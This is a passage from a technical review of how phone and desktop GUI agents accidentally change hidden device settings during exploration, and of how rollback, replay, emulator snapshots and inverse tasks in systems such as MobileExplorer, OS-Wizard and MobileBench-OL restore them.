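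For many settings, restoring an earlier state is a better remedy than VET's blocking. *Empowering Automated Mobile UI Testing with External Support* (Wang, 2022) compares VET with time-travel testing, which saves promising device states and returns to them when exploration stalls. Wang argues for prevention because an app may depend on server data that restoring the device does not change. This is a strong argument for logging out, since the server may have ended the session, but a weak one for airplane mode, which the phone stores itself.

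### Learning rules instead of buttons

VET's findings from a failed run apply to one tool and one app. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives more general rules from the failures of agents that write software. It uses 642 recorded failures on 382 tasks. Each task includes one step designed to provoke abnormal behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The rules come from 461 recordings on 282 of the tasks, and the other 100 tasks are for testing. Each rule has preconditions and exceptions, and the system loads only the rules relevant to the agent's current instruction.

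A similar system for phones could turn one airplane-mode accident into a rule covering every switch that disconnects the device, in any app. It would need recordings of failures with correctly identified causes, and screen recordings alone may not show that a setting caused the failure. Like a hand-written filter, such a rule could stop an agent before its first accident on a new phone, whereas VET has to let each tool fail on each app first.

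## MobileExplorer: going back by screen on a live phone

An agent working on somebody's phone cannot risk a failed first run like VET's. It has to undo its exploration as it goes, because the user's task continues from wherever the exploration ends. *MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this repeatedly within a single task, tapping through the interface while its model is still selecting an action, then returning to the screen where it started. The agent recognises that screen by its appearance, and the published algorithm includes no check of the phone's settings.

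### Exploring while the model reasons

Most phone agents send screenshots to a model on a server. MobileExplorer runs the model on the phone itself, which keeps the user's screens private but is slow. Huang and colleagues report that even a two-billion-parameter model took about 40 seconds on a Samsung Galaxy S24, while a tap and the resulting screen change usually take one or two seconds. Other agents leave the phone idle while the model runs, but MobileExplorer uses that time to open nearby screens and adds what it finds to the model's next prompt.

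The main model is busy, so something simpler has to choose the taps. MobileExplorer reads the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that Android provides for assistive software. It describes each clickable element in a few words taken from its label, description and identifier. A small embedding model then turns these words and the user's task into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. Each element a receives the priority

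S(a) = sim(e(a), e(G)) − λ·1[a ∈ H]

where e(a) and e(G) are the vectors for the element and the task, and sim is their cosine similarity. H is the set of elements the agent has already visited, and the last term subtracts a fixed penalty λ if a is one of them. The agent taps elements in descending order of priority, follows each branch for at most d actions, and stops when its time runs out.

The ranking happens to offer some protection. A Wi-Fi switch has little to do with writing a note, so it scores low for that task. Because probes tap listed elements, they are also less likely than Monkey's random drags to pull down quick settings. But the formula doesn't measure risk, and when the task concerns the network, the network switches score highest.

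Exploration also multiplies the number of taps. In the main experiment, a task took 186 seconds and 9.24 steps on average, or about 20 seconds per step. That is enough time for 10 to 20 interactions per step, including those needed to go back. If five of them are probing taps and, as in the earlier examples, one tap in 1,000 accidentally changes a setting, the chance of an accident during a task rises from about 0.9% to 5.4%.

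### Pressing back, then replaying from the home screen

The model chooses its action from a screenshot, so the phone must show the same screen again when the action arrives. Otherwise a tap at the chosen coordinates could hit a different control.

To recognise the screen, MobileExplorer uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image that changes little when the image changes little. Huang and colleagues name the method, pHash, without giving its settings. *MONET* (2026), which used pHash to remove duplicates from a collection of images, describes a version with three steps:

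1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of patterns ranging from coarse to fine.
3. Keep the 64 coarsest patterns and record, for each, whether its strength is above or below the median. The result is 64 bits.

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. MobileExplorer treats the starting screen s as restored if the current screen s′ satisfies

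d_H(H(s′), H(s)) ≤ τ

where H is the hash, d_H the Hamming distance and τ a small threshold. The threshold lets the agent ignore minor changes, such as a slightly different scroll position. Huang and colleagues chose screenshots for this check because a phone can capture one much faster than it can retrieve the accessibility tree.

After exploring a branch, the agent presses back up to d times. If the hashes still differ by more than the threshold, it goes to the home screen and replays every action that led from the start of the task to the starting screen. The replay helps when pressing back misses the right screen because it closes a dialog or skips a page.

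In the paper's text, the agent compares hashes after every back press during the first stage, but in the pseudocode it presses back d times and compares once. Huang and colleagues give no values for d or the threshold, and they describe no comparison after the replay.

The choice of version matters when the agent taps a switch. Android Developers explains that Back removes the current screen from a stack of visited screens. Tapping a switch normally adds no screen to that stack, so an agent that opens a page and taps a switch there has taken two actions but needs only one back press. With d = 2, the pseudocode would press back one time too many and could trigger an unnecessary replay.

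### Results in an emulator and on a phone

Huang and colleagues tested MobileExplorer on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps. They compared it with M3A, an agent that does the same tasks without exploring, and with versions of MobileExplorer that each lacked one component.

| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full MobileExplorer | 59 | 50.9% |
| Without filtering its findings by screen | 55 | 47.4% |
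| M3A, no exploration | 54 | 46.6% |
| Tapping elements at random | 49 | 42.2% |
| Without rollback | 46 | 39.7% |

Exploring without rollback led to eight fewer completed tasks than not exploring at all, which is good evidence that returning to the right screen matters. The full system completed only five more tasks than M3A, so chance may account for part of its lead. MobileExplorer also needed 15.5% fewer steps and 15.9% less time than M3A. The paper's abstract gives both savings as 23%, which does not match the detailed results.

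The benchmark apps ran in an Android emulator on a separate computer, and only the model ran on the phone or other target hardware. The 59 completed tasks therefore provide little evidence about rollback on a physical phone. An emulator can save and reload its entire state, but MobileExplorer's rollback does not use this feature.

A separate case study did use a physical phone. The agent planned trips in a travel app with crowded screens, used a stopwatch while alarms and calls interrupted it, and switched Bluetooth or Wi-Fi in the settings while other apps ran in the background. Huang and colleagues repeated each task three times. MobileExplorer was faster than M3A in every condition and succeeded about as often or more often. The researchers do not report whether any other phone setting had changed by the end.

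The MobileExplorer paper also reports how often each stage of rollback was needed. Pressing back was enough in most cases, and replay was more common on pages with many clickable elements. The paper describes the overall success rate of rollback as consistently high. The hash is its only test of rollback, so success probably means that the screens matched.

### A matching screen with Wi-Fi off

The following case is inferred from the published algorithm, not reported by Huang and colleagues. Suppose a user asks for the name of the phone's current Wi-Fi network, and the agent has reached the Settings app's main page. While the model reasons, a probe opens the network page, which scores well for this task. The next probe taps the Wi-Fi switch, which also scores well.

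Wi-Fi turns off at once. Google's guidelines for app designers recommend switches for settings that take effect immediately (Material Design's *Selection controls*), so there is no "Save" step the agent could skip to cancel the change. The agent presses back and sees the main Settings page again. The hashes match, so it treats the rollback as complete, but Wi-Fi is still off. The model then looks for the name of a network the phone is no longer connected to.

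The Wi-Fi icon at the top of the screen would probably not reveal the change. When a screenshot of 540 × 1,200 pixels is shrunk to 32 × 32, each remaining pixel covers about 17 × 38 original pixels. The icon takes up little more than that, and the hash then discards most of the fine detail. *MONET* reports that small overlays have little effect on pHash. It also reports unrelated images whose hashes differed by a single bit because they shared a rough layout, such as an object centred on a white background. Many settings pages share a rough layout too, so the agent might accept the wrong page.

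A stricter comparison would help only in part. *Data Loss Detector* (2020), a tool that looks for Android apps that lose data, compares screenshots pixel by pixel and tolerates 15 differences in every 10,000. On a 540 × 1,200 screenshot, that allows 972 pixels to change, enough for a small icon. The tool also compares the properties of every interface element. In one app, the property comparison found a changed value behind two screens that looked identical. In another case, only the screenshots showed that the app had lost its zoom level, because the properties were the same. Using both methods catches more, but neither can detect a changed setting that doesn't affect the current screen, so the agent has to read the device's state directly to find it.

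### When replay taps the switch again

Replay can change a setting even if no probe touched it. This is also an inference from the algorithm. Suppose the task is to turn on Wi-Fi and then look up an address in the browser. The agent has opened Settings, opened the Wi-Fi page and tapped the switch, so Wi-Fi is on. While the model works out the next step, a probe opens a page, and going back from it does not lead to the right screen. The agent returns to the home screen and replays its three actions. The third taps the switch again and turns Wi-Fi off.

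The list of available networks may also disappear. Comparing screen hashes might detect this, but the algorithm does not compare them after the replay. The model's next action is based on Wi-Fi being on, and the agent opens the browser while Wi-Fi is off.

If the recorded actions tap a switch m times and the agent replays them n times, the switch receives mn extra taps, and the setting ends up wrong if mn is odd. For example, if the recording contains one tap on the Wi-Fi switch, the first replay turns Wi-Fi off and a second turns it back on, so the final setting depends on how many rollbacks failed.

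A probe can also carry out the task too early. If the user wants Wi-Fi on, a probe may tap the switch while the model is still reasoning. After the agent returns to the Wi-Fi page, it carries out the model's tap, which turns Wi-Fi off again. This could have happened in the case study's settings task, but Huang and colleagues do not mention it.

Asking a model to approve each replayed tap would be an unreliable safeguard. *See, Think, Act* tested agents on 8,184 instructions to turn something on or off. In half of them, the switch was already in the requested position, so the agent should have left it alone. Most agents, including one based on GPT-5, got fewer than half of the instructions right, and all were biased towards tapping. Training models to read the switch first and compare it with the request raised accuracy by more than 30%.

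Recording and replaying the intended state, as the adb command for Wi-Fi does, would be safer than replaying the tap. Another option is to refuse to go back past such an action. The tool in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) does this for websites. It has a list of irreversible actions, which includes sending messages, making payments and changing system-wide policies. When it reaches one while backtracking, it stops and makes a new plan.

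Replay also repeats any other action that has a lasting effect. For example, it could add the same expense twice or send a second message by tapping "Send" again. MobileExplorer did slightly worse than M3A on AndroidWorld tasks that involve entering or editing data. Huang and colleagues say this is because such tasks depend more on fixed sequences of actions than on exploration. Duplicate entries may also be a cause, but the paper does not test this.

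For websites, *WebOperator* (2025) avoids some of this risk by replaying actions in a parallel browser tab. It adopts the result only if every action succeeds and every page matches its saved version. This wouldn't work for a phone's Wi-Fi setting, because tapping the switch during a replay changes the real setting.

### Judging a recovery by what happens next

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can detect hidden changes. A recovery counts as successful only if the screen matches and the same later actions produce the same outcome as before.

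To apply this test to desktop agents, they recorded successful runs and kept those that succeeded on every replay. They then returned to a point within a run, led the agent off course and gave it a limited number of steps to get back. After that, they replayed the rest of the original actions and checked whether the task still succeeded.

Agents rarely found their way back unless told to. One agent, EvoCUA-32B, recovered in fewer than 1% of cases on average. Showing agents the target screen and instructing them to return to it raised the recovery rate by an average of about 18 percentage points, but even the best agents often failed. When Bang and colleagues themselves put the agent back at an earlier point in a failed run, it solved more tasks within a few attempts than when it restarted from the beginning.

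In the Wi-Fi example, this test would expose the fault only if the remaining actions needed the connection. If they just edited a note, the task would succeed even with Wi-Fi off. The test also requires a recording of what should happen next, which an agent working on a new task does not have.

### Three kinds of recovery in PrecogUI

Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *PrecogUI*, are more explicit about what recovery restores. Their phone agent predicts how an action will change the screen layout, and tries to recover if the result is wrong. They separate three operations that people often group together as rollback:

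- **Navigation recovery** uses buttons such as Back, Close or Home, then checks visually that the agent has returned to the right place.
- **Episode restart** begins a benchmark task again from its known starting state.
- **Checkpoint restoration** loads a saved state, and is available only in emulators that support it.

Both stages of MobileExplorer's rollback work through the interface, so they are closest to navigation recovery. PrecogUI also saves the latest confirmed screenshot and layout before each action. Kang and colleagues note that this record helps only with diagnosis and planning and cannot restore an app's state.

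On three sets of long tasks, PrecogUI attempted recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of episodes. It successfully resumed 69.7% to 73.1% of those episodes through navigation or a checkpoint. It had to restart in 1.8% to 2.7% of all episodes. These figures combine navigation with checkpoints, so they do not measure how often going back through the interface worked by itself.

PrecogUI can miss a change to a switch when it compares screens. It represents a screen by the type and position of each element, and a switch usually keeps both when it flips, so a correct tap on the airplane mode switch could look like no change. A language model also checks the result, which catches many such errors. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 8.6% of transitions were correct actions that barely changed the layout. The layout rule alone misjudged 72.4% of these, and the complete system misjudged 18.3%. When PrecogUI decides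 that an action had no effect, it tries again. On a switch, the second tap would reverse the first, though Kang and colleagues report no such case.

Letting a model choose how to go back could avoid some of these errors. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *BEAP-Agent* that desktop agents often notice a mistake only several steps after making it. Their agent uses its history to plan a way back, so it could see that it had flipped a switch and flip it back. It backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts succeeded, taking 2.72 steps on average. Backtracking raised the success rate on 369 tasks from 26.3% to 28.2%, a gain of about seven tasks. But a model decides from the current page whether the agent has recovered, so it can still miss a changed setting that the page does not show.

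None of these methods can undo external effects. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They left purchases and message sending out of their autonomous tests, and recommend that a deployed agent ask the user before such actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found that rollback is rare, especially for external effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes correcting some of these effects with another action, such as a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. If no further action can correct an effect, its rollback screen marks the effect as permanent before the user agrees to go back.

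## Snapshots of emulators and virtual machines: AndroidWorld, ScreenSearch and OS-Wizard

MobileExplorer checks only what the screen shows, so it can return to the right screen with Wi-Fi still off. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine also resets state that the screen doesn't show, such as the Wi-Fi setting. This requires an emulator or virtual machine, which is a simulated phone or computer that runs as a program on another computer, called the host. The host can copy everything inside the simulated device and restore it later.

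### What a snapshot contains

An Android emulator's snapshot stores the device's settings, app state and user data, according to Android Developers' *Snapshots*. Loading the snapshot restores all of these as they were when it was saved, including which apps were open and which settings were on.

*OS-Wizard*, which explores specialised desktop software in virtual machines, saves each snapshot as a disk image, which holds everything the machine had stored, and a memory file, which holds the contents of its memory and the state of its processor and simulated hardware. To take a snapshot, the controller pauses the machine, writes the memory file and freezes the disk image. Later disk writes go to a new file, called an overlay, which records only the differences from the frozen image. To load the snapshot, the controller shuts the machine down, deletes its overlay and restarts the machine with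 an empty overlay and the matching memory file.

A snapshot's disk and memory have to match because a setting is usually stored in both. The disk keeps the value for the next restart, and memory holds the value that the running system uses. Restoring only the disk under a running system could leave the unwanted value in memory, and the system might write it back to the disk.

Loading a snapshot undoes everything that changed after it was saved, including changes nobody noticed. The repair script that malware researchers wrote for Monkey could restore only airplane mode and Wi-Fi, while a snapshot also reverses a changed language or a per-app network restriction. Loading a snapshot works even after an agent has turned off USB debugging, because the emulator does it from outside Android. However, the snapshot must have been saved beforehand, since the emulator cannot save one while adb is offline,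 according to Android Developers.

*Cuttlefish*, the Android Open Source Project's guide to a virtual Android device, recommends snapshots for tests that modify the device and could disturb later tests. Loading the snapshot after each one gives the next test a clean start.

The emulator's default settings can preserve an agent's changes instead of undoing them. By default, the emulator saves a snapshot every time it closes and loads that snapshot at the next start. If an agent leaves airplane mode on at the end of a session, the next session begins in airplane mode. To reset the device, the user has to load a snapshot taken before the agent started, or turn automatic saving off.

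### Restoring only an app's data

Some systems save much less. *MCPWorld* (2025), a test environment for agents that use desktop software, backs up only an application's data files and restores them before each task. Its developers chose this because they consider snapshots of a whole machine too large and too slow to restore for frequent resets.

An app-data snapshot can undo changes inside the app, such as a deleted note or an altered preference. It cannot restore global settings, because the operating system stores them elsewhere. It also cannot undo a per-app network restriction on Android, which the system stores outside the app's data even though it affects only that app. The app could get all its files back and still have no connection.

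### What AndroidWorld restores between tasks

AndroidWorld, the benchmark used to test MobileExplorer, resets selected parts of the device for each task. It runs on an emulated Pixel 6 with fixed versions of Android and every app (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, *AndroidWorld*, 2024). At the start of each task, the benchmark sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023. Each task has its own code for preparing the device, checking success and cleaning up.

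For example, one task asks the agent to send a text message. The setup code empties the message database, the success check searches it for the right number and text, and the cleanup code empties it again. None of these steps touches Wi-Fi, the language or airplane mode. If the agent turned on airplane mode by accident, the next task would probably start with it on. A later task about Wi-Fi might set the Wi-Fi switch itself, which would fix part of the problem. This is an inference from the published design, and Rawles and colleagues report no such case.

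Restarting the emulator would not help much either. The launch command in Google Research's setup instructions includes `-no-snapshot`, which stops the emulator from loading or saving snapshots. The emulator then boots from its disk, where Android stores the airplane mode setting.

*ColorAgent* (2025), a paper on a phone agent, also reports state carrying over in AndroidWorld, though in apps rather than global settings. When several experiments ran on the same virtual phone, some apps started differently depending on earlier tasks. The camera, for instance, could open in photo or video mode. The paper says a robust agent should cope with either starting state, but that the variation made its measurements unstable. Its fix was to reset the app before any task that used one of six apps, including the camera, the calendar and Chrome. Because this resets only individual apps, it would miss a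 changed global setting.

A lost connection might barely affect AndroidWorld scores. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and can keep their data on the phone, so an agent could still write notes, record expenses or edit a calendar offline. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that the network stayed on. A changed system language would probably lower scores more, because it would alter the text on many screens.

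*AndroidLab* (2024), a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps, packages the whole virtual phone as a ready-made image that fixes the Android version, the screen size and the state of the apps. A changed setting disappears if the next task starts from a fresh copy of the image, but it can carry over if tasks share a running copy, as in AndroidWorld. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, describes both AndroidLab and AndroidWorld as relying on expert-written scripts to set up and recover the environment. Anyone using AndroidLab to contain settings changes should therefore check when it starts a fresh copy.

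*MemGUI-Bench* uses emulator snapshots instead of scripts, because scripts work poorly with commercial apps. A script can edit the database of an open-source notes app, but it cannot easily read or change the state of the Amazon app. A snapshot copies the app's data without interpreting it. *MAS-Bench* (2025), which tests phone agents that combine taps with shortcuts, also loads a snapshot of the whole system. One snapshot serves every task, and each emulator restores its own copy, so agents working in parallel do not affect one another's devices.

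### Controlling an emulator in airplane mode

A phone controlled through adb over Wi-Fi loses its connection as soon as airplane mode turns its radio off. An emulator normally stays reachable because its adb connection runs between two programs on the host and does not pass through the simulated Wi-Fi or mobile network. Airplane mode can therefore cut the emulator's apps off from the internet while the controller keeps sending taps and taking screenshots, as with a phone on a USB cable.

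AndroidWorld depends on adb staying connected when Wi-Fi is off, because its agents act through adb. Its tasks include turning Wi-Fi off, as well as turning it on and then opening an app.

A language model that writes tests may avoid the network switches out of caution, so the prompt in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* tells it not to omit tools for Wi-Fi or airplane mode "merely from concern that they will disconnect emulator ADB". The tests have to restore the original setting. In case they fail to, the system groups tools by the part of the device they operate on and boots the emulator afresh from a base snapshot before testing each group. A test that leaves the phone offline can therefore spoil later tests in its own group but not those in the next.

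Desktop virtual machines can be easier to cut off from their controller. The OS-Wizard controller sends clicks through a forwarded network port to a server inside the virtual machine. An agent that disabled the machine's networking could stop those clicks from arriving. But the commands for saving and loading snapshots go through a separate channel on the host to QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machine, so the controller could still load an earlier state and regain control.

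### ScreenSearch: a clean Windows machine for every run

*ScreenSearch* reset the whole machine between runs, starting each run from a clean snapshot of Windows. Its explorers spent 5,524 machine-hours in 11 desktop applications and took just over a million screenshots.

The explorers spent 460 hours in one of the applications, Windows Settings. The developers' categories for clicks there include network pages, Windows Update, accounts and privacy. They report no click that disabled the network or damaged the machine. If one did, the next reset would have reversed it.

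ScreenSearch also offers its explorers only controls that belong to the application under study, so an explorer in Notepad cannot choose the network icon on the taskbar. Some clicks still open another program, a file picker or a login window. ScreenSearch logs these separately as cross-application captures and keeps the new screen out of its map of the target application. The whole collection contains 43 such captures, 20 of them from Settings. The log shows where an explorer left its application but does not record changes made inside that application. When Settings is the target, a click on any global switch counts as ordinary exploration.

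### Detecting hidden state through inconsistent results

Resets between runs do not stop hidden state from changing during a run. ScreenSearch can detect signs of this by comparing the results when explorers take the same action on the same screen. If clicking a headline sometimes opens an article and sometimes an error page, the result depends on something the screen does not show.

For each action, the system measures how evenly the results are spread, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. An action with a single result scores 0, and one that leads equally often to two different screens scores 1. D is the average over all actions tried on the screen, weighted by how often explorers tried each. The ambiguity score is

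u = ρD + 0.5(1 − ρ), with ρ = n/(n + 20)

where n is the total number of tries. With few tries, the score stays close to the neutral value of 0.5. Suppose explorers have clicked a headline 20 times and done nothing else on that screen. If every click opened the article, u is 0.25. If half the clicks opened an error page, u is 0.75.

The developers tested the measure, D, with Notepad and the clipboard, whose contents the screen does not show. They put one of two words on the clipboard and had the explorer paste. When the word was known, the result was always the same. When the two cases were pooled, D rose to its maximum of 1. But D also reached 0.971 when the clipboard sometimes updated late, even though there was no hidden difference in the starting condition. D can therefore show that results are unreliable, but not why. Repeated trials under known conditions are needed to tell a changed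 setting from a slow response.

Another experiment showed how an agent could check hidden state before acting on it. The agent had to type the word on the clipboard. Without a check, it was right half the time. When it first pasted the word, read it and pressed Undo, it was right in all 20 trials. Opening and closing the File menu was equally harmless but didn't reveal the word, and accuracy stayed at one half. For a phone that may be offline, the equivalent check would be to load a page in the app under test.

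ScreenSearch rewards an action for reaching a new screen, producing a new result, and moving to a screen with a lower ambiguity score. It can therefore reward a click that takes the application offline, because the resulting error pages can count as new, as they could in ScreenExplorer. The reset limits how long one run can collect these pages, but it doesn't remove them from the map, which all the explorers share and ScreenSearch stores outside the virtual machines.

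### How often to reset

Frequent resets leave less time for a bad setting to do harm, but they take time themselves. A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a reset takes c seconds, a step takes s seconds, the chance of an accident is p per step, and the controller resets every T steps. Resetting then adds about c/(sT) to the running time. Accidents spoil about pT/2 of the steps, by the approximation from the first section. The sum is smallest when

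T = √(2c/(ps))

Published figures give plausible values for the times. ScreenSearch took about one screenshot per 20 seconds of machine time. In *Cache Gradle Managed Devices emulator snapshot*, a change to an Android project's automated tests, a developer reports that booting an emulator and saving a snapshot took about 50 seconds. With these values and one accident per 1,000 steps, the best interval between resets is about 71 steps. Resetting then adds about 3.5% to the running time, and accidents spoil about 3.5% of the steps.

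Loading an existing snapshot should be faster than booting, by up to ten times according to Android Developers. If a reset took five seconds, the best interval between resets would fall to about 22 steps, and each of the two losses to about 1.1%. The accident rate is still only illustrative, so this interval is a rough guide to scale rather than a recommended setting. ScreenSearch's controlled comparisons used runs of 50 actions, in the same range.

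The formula leaves out the time the explorer needs after each reset to navigate from the start back to whatever it was exploring. An application's deeper functions may be a dozen clicks away, so an explorer that resets every 22 steps would spend much of its time getting to them.

### OS-Wizard: loading the nearest saved state

OS-Wizard reduces that overhead by saving snapshots partway through exploration. It models exploration as a tree, with the starting screen as the root. Each action leads to a new state one level deeper, and the explorer returns to earlier states to try other actions.

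Saving every state would take too much storage, so OS-Wizard saves those from which further exploration looks most useful. It prefers states close to the root and those reached by an action that changed the screen a lot. It can also favour states from which earlier actions have succeeded. It starts by trying ten actions from the root and ten more from each resulting state, which gives 111 states including the root. It saves the root, all ten states on the first level, and two from each group of ten on the second, 31 in total.

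To return to a state v, the controller loads the snapshot

p(v) = argmax d(u), over all u in Anc(v) ∩ S

Anc(v) is the set of states on the path from the root to v, S is the set of saved states, and d(u) is the depth of state u. The controller loads the deepest saved state on the path and then replays the remaining actions.

In the small tree below, an asterisk marks a saved state:

```
root*
├── A*
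│   ├── C*
│   │   └── E
│   │       └── G
│   └── D
│       └── F
└── B*
```

To reach G, the controller loads the snapshot of C and replays two actions, which lead to E and then to G. Starting from the root would take four actions. To reach F, the controller has to load the snapshot of A, because D has none, and again replay two actions.

Suppose the explorer turned the network off while trying something in G. Loading A to explore F turns it back on, even if no one noticed the change, whereas pressing the back button would have left it off.

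OS-Wizard also avoids MobileExplorer's problem of tapping a switch twice, because loading a snapshot before the replay returns the switch to its earlier position. If the action from C to E turned Wi-Fi on, loading the snapshot of C turns it off, and the replayed click turns it on again.

After each replayed action, OS-Wizard compares the screen with the recorded screenshot and retries a failed step up to ten times. If the first click on a switch worked but the screen was slow to update, a retry would flip the switch back unless the controller reloaded the snapshot first. OS-Wizard also accepts a looser match for applications whose content changes over time or comes from the network. This avoids false alarms but may make it harder to detect a page that failed to load. The developers report neither problem.

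### When the snapshot contains the fault

A snapshot saves unwanted settings along with wanted ones. If the action that led to C also turned the network off, C's snapshot has the network off. Reloading the snapshot won't turn the network back on, so every branch below C will start offline.

OS-Wizard checks its actions before adding them to the tree. For ordinary clicks, a model compares screenshots from before and after the click and rejects the result if it sees an error message or no real progress. This should catch a click that crashes the program, but a click that changes a setting and opens a normal-looking page would pass. The preference for large screen changes could make that page more likely to be saved.

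The risk to any one snapshot is low because at most two actions come before it. At one accident per 1,000 actions, a second-level snapshot has about a 0.2% chance of containing a fault. But that fault would reach all the parallel workers, since OS-Wizard gives them the same initial tree. To catch such faults, the controller could read the important settings before each save and compare them with their values at the root.

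### A display that would not restore

OS-Wizard also found that restoring a snapshot may not return a virtual machine to exactly its earlier state. It had used QXL, a simulated graphics card, but could not reliably restore the card's state from a snapshot. It replaced the card with Xvfb, a program that draws the desktop into ordinary memory instead of sending it to a display device, so the snapshot saved the picture along with the rest of the machine's memory.

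The Android emulator has a similar weakness. Android Developers warns that snapshots are unreliable when the emulator draws its graphics in software, and recommends using the host's graphics hardware. A laboratory that runs many emulators on servers without graphics cards may therefore need to test snapshots before relying on them. One simple test is to change several settings, load an earlier snapshot, and check that the settings have reverted and the screen still responds.

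Updates can also break a reset. An emulator's snapshots become invalid when the emulator, the Android system image or the virtual device's configuration changes, so the next start is an ordinary boot instead of a restore. If the controller counts any successful start as a reset, exploration could continue with altered settings. The controller should check that the intended snapshot loaded, and take a new one from a clean device after every update.

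### Time, memory and storage

OS-Wizard's snapshots only slightly reduced replaying. When the controller always started from the root, it replayed 15.7 actions on average to return to a state. Loading the nearest snapshot reduced this to 14.2. The snapshots cover only the first two levels of a tree that can be 16 levels deep, so each one saves at most two actions.

Most of the improvement came from going back less often. Once a branch stopped splitting, OS-Wizard followed it to the end before working on others, and the average fell to 2.7 replayed actions. The drawback for containment is that such a branch can run for about 13 actions without a reload, so a setting changed near its beginning affects the rest of it. At one accident per 1,000 actions, about 1.3% of full-length branches would include one.

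Storage grows with the number of snapshots. Each of OS-Wizard's virtual machines has 8 GiB of memory, and every snapshot needs its own memory file. If those files were full size, the 31 snapshots would take 248 GiB before counting any changes on disk. Disk state takes less space because each overlay stores only differences and several machines can share the same frozen image. MAS-Bench avoids this growth by keeping a single snapshot for all its tasks. AndroidWorld, which resets by script, needs only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space.

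Loading and saving snapshots also use a lot of the host's memory. According to Android Developers, a host that runs short of memory may move some of it to disk, which can greatly slow the operation. Copying snapshots between computers also takes time. In the Android project mentioned above, compressing a snapshot and storing it for later test runs took about 30 seconds, so the developer arranged to do it about once a week.

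These costs may explain why papers disagree about speed. *MCPWorld* describes restoring a full virtual machine as lengthy, while *MemGUI-Bench* calls its emulator snapshots instant. The first concerns desktop applications and the second phones, and in both cases speed depends on the size of the machine and the memory available on the host.

### What a snapshot does not rewind

An exploring agent normally stores its notes outside the simulated device so that resets don't erase them. MemGUI-Bench lets agents keep their memory across several attempts at a task while the phone returns to its starting state. An agent can then learn from a failure, but any false note it made while the phone was offline also survives the reset.

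To correct such a note, the developers need to know when the setting changed. They could record the important settings at each step, or at least before each reset. If they checked only at the end of a run, they would know that some observations were unreliable but not which ones, so discarding the whole run would be safer.

Loading a snapshot also leaves server state unchanged, so external effects remain. This can create a mismatch between the device and a service. For example, if an agent logs out and the controller then loads an earlier snapshot, the app may look logged in although the server has ended the session.

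Benchmark developers reduce these effects by avoiding personal accounts. MemGUI-Bench uses apps such as Amazon, Apartments.com and Citymapper without logging in, so there is no account to alter. MAS-Bench uses dedicated test accounts for services such as Gmail and YouTube. It claims only that this keeps recommendations "relatively stable", since the services can still change their content and respond to what earlier agents did.

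Whole-machine snapshots also work only on simulated devices, but some agents have to work on real phones. MemGUI-Bench names two benchmarks, SPA-Bench and A3, that include mainstream apps and depend partly on physical devices. Both require someone to reset the environment by hand.

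## Resetting physical phones: MobileBench-OL and Darwin Mobile Agent

A controller can reload a simulated phone from a snapshot, but many everyday apps do not run properly on simulated phones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) run *MobileBench-OL*, a benchmark of 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps, on three physical phones. They rejected emulators because these often crash, run commercial apps unreliably and do not support signing in. Each phone has all 80 apps installed and signed in with real accounts. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also prefer physical phones for *AndroidLens*, a benchmark of 571 long tasks, because some commercial apps are unreliable on virtual ones.

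Physical phones also expose agents to live services. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with more than 100 physical phones and says that simulated ones don't fully reproduce changing content, permission requests, unexpected pop-ups and unstable networks. Live services also make a phone hard to return to an earlier state. *Trace2World* (2026) notes that an exploratory action in a real app can change data on a server or complete a transaction, and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) calls data collection on real phones "hard to reset".

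*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that supports both emulators and physical phones. Its emulators start every episode from a clean state and restart periodically so that leftover changes don't build up. The system can also read an emulator's app data to check whether a task succeeded, but it has no root access on physical phones, so a model judges success from the final screen instead.

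### Undoing one task with another

Wu and colleagues had to restore their phones without snapshots. Some MobileBench-OL tasks make lasting changes, such as turning on senior mode in the shopping app Pinduoduo, which alters the app's appearance. For each of these tasks, the researchers wrote an inverse task, a set of step-by-step instructions that an agent follows to undo the change.

In the inverse for senior mode, the agent should open its personal page in Pinduoduo and look for a "Close Large Text" button in the upper right corner. If the button is there, the agent should tap it and then "Close Senior Mode". If it is missing, senior mode is already off and the agent should stop. This check avoids the problem with MobileExplorer's replay, where a second tap on a switch could reverse the first.

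Another inverse turns off a message filter in the video app Bilibili. Before turning off the filter, the agent must switch the app to light mode if the background is black. The original task never mentions the app's theme, so this step can also undo a change that the task didn't cause.

Wu and colleagues sort the benchmark's tasks into four categories:

| Category | Example task | How the benchmark handles it |
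|---|---|---|
| Task-level reset | Turn on senior mode in Pinduoduo | An inverse task written for this task alone |
| App-level reset | Search for a share price in the news app Toutiao | One inverse, clearing the search history, for all searches in the app |
| No reset needed | Open the first article in Toutiao's picture channel and like it | Nothing |
| Infeasible | Mark all Bilibili messages as read | A looser definition of success |

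Despite its name, the third category may include actions with lasting effects. A like on an article, for example, may remain on the account and affect what the app recommends, though Wu and colleagues treat it as leaving no lasting change. The like probably has little effect on the next run, since the first article in a news channel changes often.

For the infeasible tasks, the benchmark accepts either the action or evidence that it has already happened. For example, an agent asked to mark messages as read succeeds if it does so or if it opens the message page and finds none unread. This keeps the task usable but can make it easier for the second agent tested than for the first.

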